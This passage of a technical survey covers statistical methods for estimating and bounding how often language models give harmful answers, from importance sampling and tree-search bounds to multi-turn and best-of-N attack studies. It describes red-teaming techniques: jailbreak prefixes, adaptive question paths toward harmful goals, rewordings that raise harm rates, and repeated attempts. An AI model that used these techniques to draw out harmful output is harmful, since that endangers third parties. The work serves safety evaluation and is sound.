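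Importance sampling is better suited to showing that a model is unsafe. By Markov's inequality, a twentieth of the estimate is a 95% lower confidence bound on p, so an estimate of 0.01 gives a lower bound of 0.0005.

### Long chains and hidden chains

Angell and colleagues mix the two models at every token instead of choosing one model for each whole output. Each token comes from the target's distribution with probability α and otherwise from the variant's. This also meets the support condition, but the limit of 1/α now applies to each token separately, and the limits multiply. Suppose α is 0.5 and a harmful output contains k tokens that the variant would never write, while the two models' probabilities match for all the others. The proposal is then 2^k times less likely than the target to write that output.

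With 500 draws, the total probability that can go unobserved at the 5% level rises from 0.012 when k is 1 to 0.19 when k is 5. From k = 8 onwards there is no limit, because the run could miss such outputs even if the target always wrote them. A chain of thought of several thousand tokens can easily contain eight disagreements.

The researchers also let the less safe model generate only the beginning of an output and have the target generate the rest. Only the opening tokens then need a correction, which keeps the importance weights from becoming extreme. This works well if the opening determines whether the model refuses. But a reasoning model may start reasoning towards compliance thousands of tokens into the chain. The target is generating on its own by that point, so it may do this as rarely as in ordinary sampling.

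Weights become erratic in long outputs even when the variant can write everything that the target can. An output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the two models' probabilities typically differ by about 10% per token. The median weight is then 0.61 times the average weight after 100 tokens, 0.007 times after 1,000, and about 2 × 10^-22 times after 10,000. At such lengths the average depends on a few enormous weights that a run of ordinary size never contains, so the estimate is almost always far too low.

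If the provider hides the chain, an outsider can't calculate the weights, because they depend on the target's probability for the chain as well as for the answer. Leaving the chain out of the ratio makes the estimate unreliable. In the two-chain example, the estimate would be 0.25 with the variant that writes the rare chain half the time, and 0.000001 with the variant that never writes it. The developer can calculate the weights because it has both models and the full text.

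### Extrapolating from the variant to the model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026) avoid weights altogether. They build a series of models between the variant and the target, measure how often each one complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the target. To build the series, they combine the two models' logits, the scores that the software converts into token probabilities:

logits(t) = t · target logits + (1 − t) · variant logits

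The combination equals the variant at t = 0 and the target at t = 1. At each token, the software computes both sets of logits and samples from the combination.

The researchers observed that once the compliance rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as t rises. This would be expected if a single choice between two tokens decided whether the model complied, because the log-odds would change exactly linearly with t, and small probabilities nearly equal their odds. For whole answers, the linear trend is only an empirical pattern.

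The procedure looks for the value of t at which compliance reaches 50%. It starts at 0.95 and goes down in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step. It then goes back up, sampling up to 100 answers per step, and stops when a step yields no compliant answer. To estimate the rate at t = 1, it fits a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extends it. For example, if the rate were 40% at t = 0.5 and 4% at t = 0.7, it would fall by a factor of ten for every 0.2, and the estimate for the target would be about 0.0013. If fewer than two steps yield any compliant answers, the procedure returns a default of one in a million. This happened for fewer than one prompt in a hundred.

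Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on one model, Qwen 3 4B, with prompts from a set of 200 harmful requests. They kept the prompts that produced no compliant answers in 100 samples and divided them into those with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 and those with none. Counting needed up to 30 times as many samples to separate the two groups as well as extrapolation did. Extrapolation also did better than importance sampling, although their version drew from the variant alone, without the mixing and selection that Angell and colleagues used.

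The measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the group with some compliance gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen prompt from the other group. This depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too low. The result therefore supports using the method to find the riskiest prompts, but a safety claim requires knowing the size of p, and the 30-fold saving doesn't apply to estimating it.

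A second route to harm can make the curve depart from a straight line. In the two-chain example, suppose that the variant writes the rare chain as seldom as the target does, but complies after the common chain with probability 0.999999. The compliance rate is then about 20% at t = 0.55, 6% at t = 0.6 and 1.6% at t = 0.65. A line through these points gives an estimate of 0.000002 for the target, less than a two-hundredth of the true value. The curve flattens out at about 0.0005 because that is the probability of harm through the rare chain, and this probability hardly changes with t. To see the flat part, an evaluator would need thousands of answers at a single value of t, about as many as it takes to measure p directly.

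The line could also overestimate p, if compliance dropped suddenly as t approached 1. A confidence interval for the fitted line would account for sampling error in the measured rates but not for a change in the curve's shape beyond them, so extrapolation gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

For reasoning models, it has the practical advantages of needing no product of ratios over a long chain and working for any pass-or-fail test, including a long conversation in which a second program tries to provoke harm.

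### Forecasting the worst prompt

The wording of a request can matter more than the choice of estimator. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, none meant to trick the target model, and found that rewording could shift the estimated harm probability by several orders of magnitude. They checked this by sampling 100 answers per prompt for a subset of 100 requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of these requests in their original wording and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimate.

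Users will send prompts that no evaluator has tested, so a developer may want to forecast the highest harm probability among them. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose harm probability is at most τ. If N new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, then

Pr(at least one has p above τ) = 1 − F(τ)^N

If one prompt in a thousand exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts does. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and accurately forecast the worst case in the remaining 70%. A random split puts rewordings of the same request into both groups, so this forecast was easier than one for entirely new requests.

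The forecast is least reliable at the highest thresholds, which matter most. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation prompts exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1 and the forecast risk is zero for any number of new prompts. But even if those 2,300 are independent draws, by the rule of three up to 0.13% of prompts might exceed τ. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds τ would be 73%.

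*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond the highest observed value by using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the size of the sample. An evaluator can fit a curve to the worst prompts in a small set and extend it to a much larger one. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones's group found that estimating each prompt's harm probability by sampling took too much compute, so they used the probability of a fixed, hand-written harmful text instead. If the judge would call that text harmful, its probability is a lower bound on the prompt's harm probability. The extrapolation adds an error that can go in either direction, so the forecast is an estimate rather than a lower bound.

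Pernice and Aranguri point out that the trend in such a forecast may reflect the mix of prompts in the dataset more than the model's behaviour on any one prompt. The two kinds of extrapolation therefore estimate different things, and a developer may need both.

### Estimates from the model's activations

All of these methods depend on finding harmful outputs somewhere, if only in the variant. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether an evaluator can estimate the probability of an output without finding an example of it. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a given result. The probability of that result is still easy to estimate, because the results behave like random numbers.

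Their experiments used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and prompts made of random tokens such as hexadecimal digits or pieces of Python code. The model always chose its highest-scoring next token, so only the prompt was random. The task was to estimate how likely the model was to choose a particular token. The researchers picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true values with about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

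Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that search for prompts leading to the chosen token. When the search finds no such prompt, the estimate is zero. Quadratic logit decomposition records the model's final activations for random prompts and splits each one into two parts. It then combines the first part from every prompt with the second part from every other prompt, treating the parts as independent. 65,000 real activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the chosen token. In these tests, importance sampling was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

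*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) added a method based on splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one point in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, the probability of passing all six thresholds is one in a million.

In this version, each point is an activation, and its score is the margin by which the chosen token beats its strongest competitor. The algorithm starts with a population of random points, discards those that score below a threshold and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that would take a point below the threshold. It raises the threshold and repeats until the chosen token ranks first. The estimate is the product of the fractions of points that survived each round.

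Splitting is unbiased in its ideal form, but here the random moves follow a distribution fitted to the model's activations, so the estimate is a probability under that distribution. For prompts of hexadecimal digits, some estimates were far too low, and Parulekar and Liu traced this to a poor fit for extreme activations. The algorithm can also find activations that no actual prompt would produce.

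### When underestimates cost more

Which method looks best depends on how heavily the evaluator penalises underestimates. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura-Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − log(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For estimates 100 times too low or too high, the losses are 94 and 3.6. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true values. An evaluator testing a real model can't fit such a formula because the true values are unknown.

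Parulekar and Liu replaced this with a family of losses that stay finite when the estimate is zero and have an adjustable penalty for underestimation, then ran the same benchmark on the same three small models. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates roughly equally, splitting was the most accurate method for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition for the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimation was heavy, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its estimates were usually too high. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The adjustment in the earlier tests raised those zeros to sensible values, which may partly explain why importance sampling came out ahead there.

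Quadratic logit decomposition thus tends to overestimate, which is the safer error for a claim that harm is rare. But this tendency was observed on a benchmark and does not guarantee an upper bound. The method overestimates because it treats the two parts of each activation as independent when they are not, and in another model the same mistake could make the estimates too low. Parulekar and Liu describe their own method as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety. Even their reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to about four events in 4.3 billion prompts, with a standard error of 48%.

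Choosing a loss that penalises underestimates more heavily doesn't produce an upper bound either. The Itakura-Saito loss and its adjustable relatives are proper scoring rules, so an evaluator who is unsure of p minimises the expected loss by reporting the average of the values they think possible, however lopsided the penalties are. Someone who considers 0.000001 and 0.0005 equally likely should report about 0.00025, which is too low half the time, whereas an upper bound would have to be 0.0005.

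### Bounding the time until the first harmful answer

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, offer a guarantee on the safe side. Instead of p, they consider T, the number of answers a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first harmful one. A small p means a large T, so a cautious claim needs a lower bound on T. If L is the bound, the aim is

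Pr(T ≥ L) ≥ 90%

In the two-chain example, the chance that the first 210 answers are all harmless is 90%, so the largest valid bound is 211.

The method uses a model that predicts, from a prompt's text, how many answers can be sampled before a harmful one is likely to appear. The researchers train it on prompts for which they have sampled many answers. Because its predictions may be badly wrong, they check them on a separate set of calibration prompts. They then set a lower bound on the number of answers before harm appears, cautious enough that the first harmful answer comes before the bound for at most an estimated 10% of prompts. A new prompt needs only one run of the prediction model, with no sampling.

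Calibration takes most of the compute, because checking a bound of 1,000 for one prompt can take up to 1,000 answers. To stay within a compute budget, the researchers select calibration prompts at random, with probabilities that depend on how much compute each prompt is predicted to need. They sample answers to each selected prompt up to its predicted bound and skip the other prompts. A selected prompt that had a one in four chance of selection counts four times, which keeps the estimated error rate unbiased.

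Large weights weaken the guarantee. With 20,000 calibration prompts and no weight above 1, the paper's theorem guarantees that the bound holds at least 87% of the time instead of 90%, apart from a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration set. If weights can be as high as 10, the guarantee drops to 72%. It holds regardless of the prediction model's quality, and even when the answers to one prompt depend on each other, as they do when an attacker adapts each attempt to the previous reply.

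Davidov and colleagues tested the method by having Llama 3.2 1B complete 99,442 half-sentences. They generated about 30 million completions and used a classifier to identify the toxic ones. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget. Without calibration the bounds were needlessly low, and a simpler way of spreading the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

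The researchers capped all of their bounds below 2,400 answers. For a single prompt with independent answers, a 90% chance of no harmful answer in 2,400 would correspond to a p of about 0.00004. A bound of a million would require sampling up to a million answers for each selected calibration prompt, so the method spreads the sampling over many prompts but still requires observing long runs of harmless answers.

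The 90% guarantee is an average over prompts. Suppose that 95% of prompts never lead to harm and 5% do so every time. A bound of 1,000 for every prompt is then valid because it is right for 95% of them, even though it is wrong for every dangerous one. A developer also cannot pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and claim 90% for that group. However high a valid set of bounds is, the average harm probability could still be 10%, since a tenth of the prompts could produce harm on the first answer. The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for dangerous prompts.

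## Adding up exact probabilities, and proving a model unsafe

An evaluator who can read token probabilities can prove a lower bound on the harm probability p by adding up the exact probabilities of distinct outputs that the judge labels harmful. Subtracting the total probability of known harmless outputs from 1 gives an equally certain upper bound, but for a long chain of thought that bound stays very close to 1.

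### The tree of possible outputs

Everything a model could write after a prompt forms a tree. The root is the empty text. Each unfinished text has one branch for each token in the vocabulary, labeled with that token's probability. A path ends at the token that marks the end of the output. The probability of a finished output is the product of the probabilities along its path. For a reasoning model, the path runs through the chain of thought and then the answer, so the same answer after two different chains counts as two outputs.

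The harm probability p is the total probability of all the harmful outputs in the tree. If an evaluator has found only some of them, their probabilities add up to at most p, because the missing outputs could only add to the total. This holds whether the evaluator found the outputs by random sampling, with an attack program or by typing guesses, as long as they count each output once and take its probability from the model under test.

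If each kind of chain in the two-chain example is a single text with one possible refusal and one possible harmful answer after it, the tree has four outputs:

| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| Common chain, refusal | 0.998999 |
| Common chain, harmful answer | 0.000001 |
| Rare chain, refusal | 0.0005 |
| Rare chain, harmful answer | 0.0005 |

Finding the last output is enough for a lower bound of 0.0005, which is 99.8% of p.

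This sum is a lower bound in every run, whereas the ELBO is a lower bound only on average. The sum also has no error rate, so the evaluator can stop at any time, combine the results of several searches and report the highest total. Further searching can raise the bound but never lower it.

### Searching for harmful outputs

Nazeri and colleagues built a search that explores the tree from the root. They first collected 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from a model without restrictions, and computed the average difference between the two groups' activations. The search gives each unfinished text a score that rises with its probability and with the similarity between its activations and this difference. It repeatedly takes the highest-scoring text and extends it with each of the 10 or 20 most likely next tokens. When the judge labels a text harmful, the search adds its probability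 to the bound and stops extending that text. The researchers use half of the budget for this search and the other half to complete the most promising texts by adding the most likely token at each step.

With a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting, the main experiments gave non-zero lower bounds between about 4 × 10^-34 and 6 × 10^-7. The same number of tokens was enough for only about 11 to 95 complete answers, none of them harmful, so counting gave Clopper-Pearson upper bounds between 0.04 and 0.28. The table shows some of the results with 10 tokens considered at each step.

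| Model | Temperature | Sound lower bound | Upper bound from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.264 |
| Phi-4 | 0.6 | 8 × 10^-23 | 0.264 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 2 × 10^-14 | 0.264 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.2 | 4 × 10^-19 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.6 | 8 × 10^-8 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0 | 4 × 10^-7 | 0.052 |

Even in the best case, the upper bound is about 80,000 times the lower bound. The search is most useful when sampling finds no harmful answers. In one of the additional experiments, about a tenth of the sampled answers were harmful, and counting them gave a lower confidence bound of 0.027, while the search gave a lower bound of 6 × 10^-16 with the same budget.

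These bounds apply to a model that samples only from its 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step. Discarding the other tokens makes the remaining ones more probable. If the 10 most likely tokens have a total probability of 90% at every step, a 100-token text is about 38,000 times as likely under restricted sampling as under ordinary sampling. A lower bound for the restricted model could therefore exceed the harm probability of the unrestricted one. An evaluator can correct this by recomputing the probabilities of the texts found, without the restriction.

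In most of the experiments, an output counted as harmful if it contained any keyword from a list. This test counts a refusal that names a listed substance as harmful, and it misses a dangerous answer that avoids the keywords. The result is therefore a lower bound on the probability that a keyword appears, not on the probability that the answer is harmful.

The method also assumes that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows. The probability of an unfinished text covers all its continuations, so adding it to the bound is correct only if every continuation is harmful. A keyword list always meets this condition, because later tokens can't remove a word. A judge that considers the meaning of the whole text might stop classing it as harmful, for example if the model gives false medical advice and then corrects it.

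### Bounds from both sides

Any probability that doesn't belong to a known harmless output might belong to a harmful one, so p is at most 1 minus the total probability of the harmless outputs found. In the two-chain example, the refusal after the common chain gives an upper bound of 0.001001. Adding the refusal after the rare chain lowers it to 0.000501, which is exactly p.

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes both bounds in one search. The program always extends the most probable unfinished text, and the judge labels each output once it is complete. The search stops when every unfinished text is below a chosen probability. The researchers proved that no search that extends one text per forward pass can reach that point in fewer passes.

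The worked example is an imaginary model that answers a harmless request with short computer commands, some of which delete files or change permissions. After eight forward passes, the program has found harmless commands with a total probability of 0.58 and a harmful one with probability 0.09. The probability of harm is therefore between 0.09 and 0.42, and the gap of 0.33 is the probability of the texts the program hasn't resolved. If the judge can reject a forbidden command as soon as it appears, the lower bound rises to 0.17 with three fewer passes.

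The program also drops unlikely tokens to save memory, but it treats their probability as unresolved. Its bounds therefore hold for sampling from the full vocabulary, unlike those of Nazeri and colleagues.

Suresh and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts designed to provoke harm. They called a prompt risky if they could prove its harm probability was above 10%, safe if they could prove it was below 10%, and open otherwise. When the harm was leaking an email address and answers had at most 16 tokens, 15 to 26 forward passes per prompt brought the average gap between the bounds to 0.043 or less. Toxic text of up to 32 tokens was harder. For Qwen3-4B, 54 of 300 prompts were risky, 142 were safe and 104 remained open. Verification took about two minutes per prompt.

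They also compared BEAVER with their own implementation of the search by Nazeri and colleagues, using 50 toxicity prompts and matched budgets. For Gemma 3 12B, BEAVER proved 47 prompts risky and the other search proved 20. The other search can't prove any prompt safe, because it adds up only harmful outputs.

Even a sound bound depends on accurate token probabilities, and the software that runs large models doesn't return exactly the same probabilities every time. When Suresh and colleagues repeated a run with identical settings, 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts changed category.

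### Too many chains to add up

The gap between the bounds closes slowly even for short answers. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B on a task where the harm was insecure code of up to 32 tokens:

| Largest unresolved text | Forward passes per prompt | Gap between bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.39 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.15 |

Each row takes about five times as many passes as the one before and reduces the gap by a little over a third. If both trends continued, reaching a gap of 0.001 would take hundreds of billions of passes per prompt.

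When chains are long, the search may cover only a tiny fraction of the total probability. Suppose a chain contains 100 points at which the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, and every other token is certain. There are then 2^100, or about 10^30, equally likely chains. An evaluator who shows that a billion of them always lead to harmless answers has accounted for less than 10^-21 of the total probability, so the upper bound is still above 1 − 10^-21.

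The lower bound also stays close to zero. If one in a thousand of those chains is dangerous, with h(c) = 0.5, then p is about 0.0005, as in the two-chain example. Even a search that found a billion dangerous chains and nothing else would prove only that p is at least 4 × 10^-22. Counting harmful answers in a random sample is far more informative. Five among 10,000 give a 95% lower bound of 0.0002 and a 95% upper bound of 0.0011. A random sample provides evidence about chains that nobody has drawn, whereas a chain must be examined before it can tighten a sound bound.

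Labelling unfinished texts can save work, mainly in raising the lower bound. Labelling a single opening as harmful can add a large share of the probability to that bound at once. Reducing the upper bound normally requires complete outputs, because harm may still follow a harmless opening.

The bounds also tighten when the model has fewer tokens to choose from. With a temperature of 0.7 and sampling restricted to the most likely tokens, the average gap between them on the code task fell from 0.25 to 0.01. If the model always picks the most likely token, it has only one possible output, and both bounds equal p, which is then 0 or 1. But these bounds apply only if the developer deploys the model with the same settings.

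### When the answer departs from the chain

If users see only the answer, the judge has to wait for the answer before labeling a text harmful. Labeling a chain harmful as soon as it describes how to do something dangerous would shorten the search, but the model may go on to refuse, which breaks the assumption that a harmful text stays harmful. Suppose that a model drafts dangerous instructions in 1% of its chains and then refuses after 95% of those chains, and that its other chains never lead to harm. Then p is 0.0005, but adding up the drafts gives a supposed lower bound of up to 0.01, which is 20 times too high.

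Treating a chain as harmless because it decides to refuse is also risky. Suresh and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of 10 prompts per task from two reasoning models and computed sound bounds on h(c), the harm probability of the answer after each chain. They then looked for chains that appeared safe but had a proven h(c) above 10%:

| Model | Toxic text, after a chain that decides to refuse | Insecure code, after a chain whose draft passes the judge |
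|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 6 of 103 | 11 of 49 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 9 of 301 | 80 of 164 |

In the code cases that the researchers inspected, the draft in the chain stopped before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in the answer. The model therefore hadn't necessarily switched from secure to insecure code between the chain and the answer.

Fixing the chain makes the tree much smaller, but the bounds on h(c) were still loose. The program could prove that h(c) was below 10% for only one of the 301 chains in which the larger model decided to refuse toxic requests, because a refusal can be worded in so many ways.

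An evaluator can use such proofs, like directly computed values of h(c), to count the sampled chains whose h(c) exceeds a threshold. If the evaluator samples 3,000 chains and proves that h(c) is below a threshold of 0.1 for all of them, the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.101. If the evaluator instead drew one answer after each chain and found them all harmless, the bound would be 0.001, with much less work. The proofs help only when they show that h(c) is far smaller than 0.1.

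### Refuting a claim of safety

A lower bound can show that a safety claim is false. If a developer states that p is at most 0.0001, the single harmful output in the two-chain example refutes the claim, because its exact probability is 0.0005. Anyone with the weights can check the calculation without knowing how the evaluator found the output.

Nazeri and colleagues write that their harmful outputs show the model can't be certified as safe, but that follows only if "safe" means a harm probability below their bound. At ordinary temperatures, a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so harm is rarely impossible. If p were 4 × 10^-34, a model that gave a billion answers a day would take about 10^22 years on average to give a harmful one. The true p may be much higher.

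A lower bound of zero is no evidence of safety, because every probability is at least zero. The search on Phi-4 at temperature 0.2 returned zero, but the upper bound from counting still allowed p to be as high as 0.26. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the same problem in a search for memorised training text. This search keeps a limited number of continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of those that nearly match the original. If it discards every matching continuation, the bound is zero, even for a text that the model can reproduce.

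For the same reason, a higher lower bound doesn't prove that one model is more dangerous than another. The search may have worked better on the model with the higher bound. To rank two models, an evaluator needs one model's lower bound to exceed the other's upper bound.

### Lower bounds for whole conversations

Evaluators who can't read token probabilities can still refute a safety claim by counting. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, bounded the probability that a model reveals dangerous information at some point in a conversation of five questions. They used 68 harmful goals, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote 100 milder questions on related subjects, such as the work of a relevant historical figure. The researchers linked questions with similar meanings and drew conversations in four ways:

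- five different questions at random, each with a 20% chance of a jailbreak (text meant to get around safety training) in front of it
- a path of linked questions
- a path of linked questions that ends close to the harmful goal
- an adaptive path that tends to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal

For each goal and method, they sampled 50 conversations, asked GPT-4o whether any reply revealed the dangerous information, and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds across the cybercrime goals for two of the four methods.

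| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Adaptive path |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| Mistral Large | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.37 to 0.66 | 0.39 to 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.09 to 0.31 | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Nova Premier | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

DeepSeek-R1's lower bound of 0.72 corresponds to 42 or 43 dangerous conversations out of 50. This is a confidence bound, so it could be wrong by chance, but it is strong evidence against a claim that the model rarely helps with cybercrime. Nova Premier's lower bound is zero because the judge found no harm in any of its 50 conversations, a result that is still consistent with a 7% probability of harm.

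The results depend heavily on how the conversations are drawn. The typical lower bound for Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.03 with random questions and 0.20 with the adaptive path. Each bound applies to the average probability of a harmful answer over one distribution of conversations, and ordinary users may rarely have conversations like these. But some sequence of questions must be at least as likely as the average to produce a harmful answer, so an attacker who found it could succeed at least that often.

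Wang and colleagues also measured how often the models revealed dangerous information when asked each question on its own. For DeepSeek-R1 and cybercrime, the lower bound for conversations exceeded this rate by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 combinations of goal and method. This is partly because a conversation gives the model five chances to reveal something. But models also sometimes answered a harmful question in the middle of a conversation after refusing it on its own.

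Suresh and colleagues combined sound bounds for single prompts with counting across prompts. They drew 300 prompts at random from a large set of attacks and counted those with a proven harm probability above 10%. For Llama 3.3 70B and insecure code, they counted 155, which shows with 95% confidence that at least 46% of the prompts in the whole set have a harm probability above 10%. They left unresolved prompts out of the count, so the program's failures can only lower this bound.

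## When a valid bound does not protect

Suppose a judge finds no harm in 3,000 answers. The rule of three then gives a 95% upper bound of 0.001 on the harm probability p. The calculation is correct, but the bound applies only to one version of one model, with fixed settings, on prompts from one distribution, labelled by one judge, under a plan that the evaluator settled before the first run. If any of these differs in practice, the probability of harm can be many times higher than the bound.

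### The prompt an attacker would choose

A bound over a distribution of prompts limits only the average probability of harm. If the upper bound is u, prompts that make up a share w of the test can have an average harm probability of up to u/w. With a bound of 0.001, the model could give harmful answers 10% of the time on a topic that accounts for 1% of the prompts. When m prompts are equally likely, the limit for any one of them is m × u. For 1,000 prompts and a bound of 0.001, that limit is 1, so an attacker might still find a prompt that leads to harm every time.

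Ordinary users also change the mix of prompts. If no prompt is more than r times as common in use as in the test, the harm probability in use is at most r times the test's upper bound u. For example, if chemistry questions make up 2% of the test and 10% of real traffic, and the traffic is otherwise similar, then r is 5 and the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.005.

The average does limit how many bad prompts there can be. By Markov's inequality, if the average harm probability is at most 0.001, then at most 1% of prompts have a harm probability of 0.1 or more. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer whose users send typical prompts, but an attacker can easily try a few hundred prompts and may find one of the bad ones.

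A bound is therefore hard to interpret without an exact description of the prompt distribution. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for writing such descriptions. A Lumos program picks linked items at random from a graph, inserts them into a template to make a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and passes the judge's label to a method such as Clopper-Pearson. Anyone can read the program, run it again or change a line. The distributions they wrote differ widely:

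- the random and adaptive paths through linked questions from *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*
- pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender, both preceded by the same random mix of jailbreak instructions
- medical questions built from a graph with over 100,000 nodes and 4 million links
- driving scenes from the viewpoint of an autonomous car

The image-reading model Qwen-VL had at least a 90% chance of giving an incorrect or unsafe response to scenes of right turns in the rain. If such scenes made up 1% of a general driving test, they would add at most one percentage point to the overall failure rate. In another test, Chaudhary and colleagues combined counting with the sound bounds from BEAVER and found that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given prompts designed to extract it.

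Even within one topic, the probability of harm depends on the wording. When Angell and colleagues reworded a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the highest estimated harm probability on Phi-4 was 0.19, about 200,000 times that of the original. Some guarantees cover every wording close to the original, but not rewordings this different. Chen and colleagues certified one safety detector against any change of about two tokens on average, and another against about six if the attacker could change only the end of the text. When they attacked several fixed defences with full knowledge of how each worked, most of the defended models refused almost none of the requests.

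An evaluator can instead include the attack in the test by having an attack program write a new prompt for each run. The resulting bound applies only to that attack program with the budget it had.

### A thousand attempts

A harm probability of 0.001 per answer is low for a person who asks once. For someone who keeps asking until the model complies, the relevant number is the chance of at least one harmful answer in K independent attempts:

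1 − (1 − p)^K

| Attempts | Chance of harm if p = 0.001 | Chance for the two-chain model | Clean runs needed to keep the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 59 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 5,800 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 58,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 580,000 |

The last column is for 95% confidence and a single prompt. The evaluator needs about 58 clean runs for each attempt the attacker can make.

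Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found a harmful answer. With 100 answers per request at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, a language model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer for 25 of the 50 requests. These results are compatible because, if each answer had a 0.7% chance of being harmful, half the requests would produce a harmful answer within 100 attempts, but there would still be a 70% chance that 50 single answers were all harmless.

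In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) made the same comparison for four models on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. With three answers per prompt at temperature 0, the models had average safety scores between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. With up to 100 answers per prompt, every model failed at least once on more prompts, and failures appeared in many categories that had seemed free of them.

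Repeated answers provide this extra evidence only if they are independent. Broadwater warns that shared servers may make answers resemble each other, which would make the uncertainty larger than the formulas give. At temperature 0, a perfectly repeatable system would give the same answer all 100 times it received a prompt. If none of 9,000 answers to 90 randomly chosen prompts were harmful, they would then count as only 90 runs, and the upper bound would be 3.3% instead of 0.03%. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require each run to start from the same state with new random numbers. They also require the judge to start a fresh session each time and to stay unchanged throughout the test.

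The average harm probability across a set of prompts doesn't determine how many of them an attacker can break. If 50 prompts all have a harm probability of 0.001, about 63% of them lead to harm within 1,000 attempts each. If one prompt accounts for the whole average, only that prompt does, or 2% of the set. By Jensen's inequality, treating every prompt as having the average probability can only overstate the share broken, so the result is a safe upper limit on the probability of breaking a randomly chosen prompt.

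Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict this share from a small test. They used 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two judges. After 1,000 attempts per request, between 72% and 100% of the requests had led to harm, depending on the combination of attack method, model and judge.

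The obvious prediction takes the observed harm rate for each request in 100 attempts and puts it into the formula above. This was off by 12 percentage points on average. It treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable, although its harm probability could easily be 1%. The researchers instead assumed that harm probabilities vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks as a power of the number of attempts:

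unbroken after N = unbroken after n × (n/N)^a

The exponent a comes from fitting the curve to the small test. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, about 16% remain unbroken after 1,000. This method reduced the average error to 1.7 percentage points. In one case, it predicted that 89% of requests would break, while the simple method predicted 65%. The true figure was 88%.

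The prediction is still an estimate. It depends on the shape of the curve near zero, where 100 attempts provide little information about any single request, and it implies that every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters broke fewer requests than a trained attack program on the first attempt, but more by the 15th. A developer who ranks attacks by single attempts may therefore focus on the wrong threat.

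### Many bounds, one confidence level

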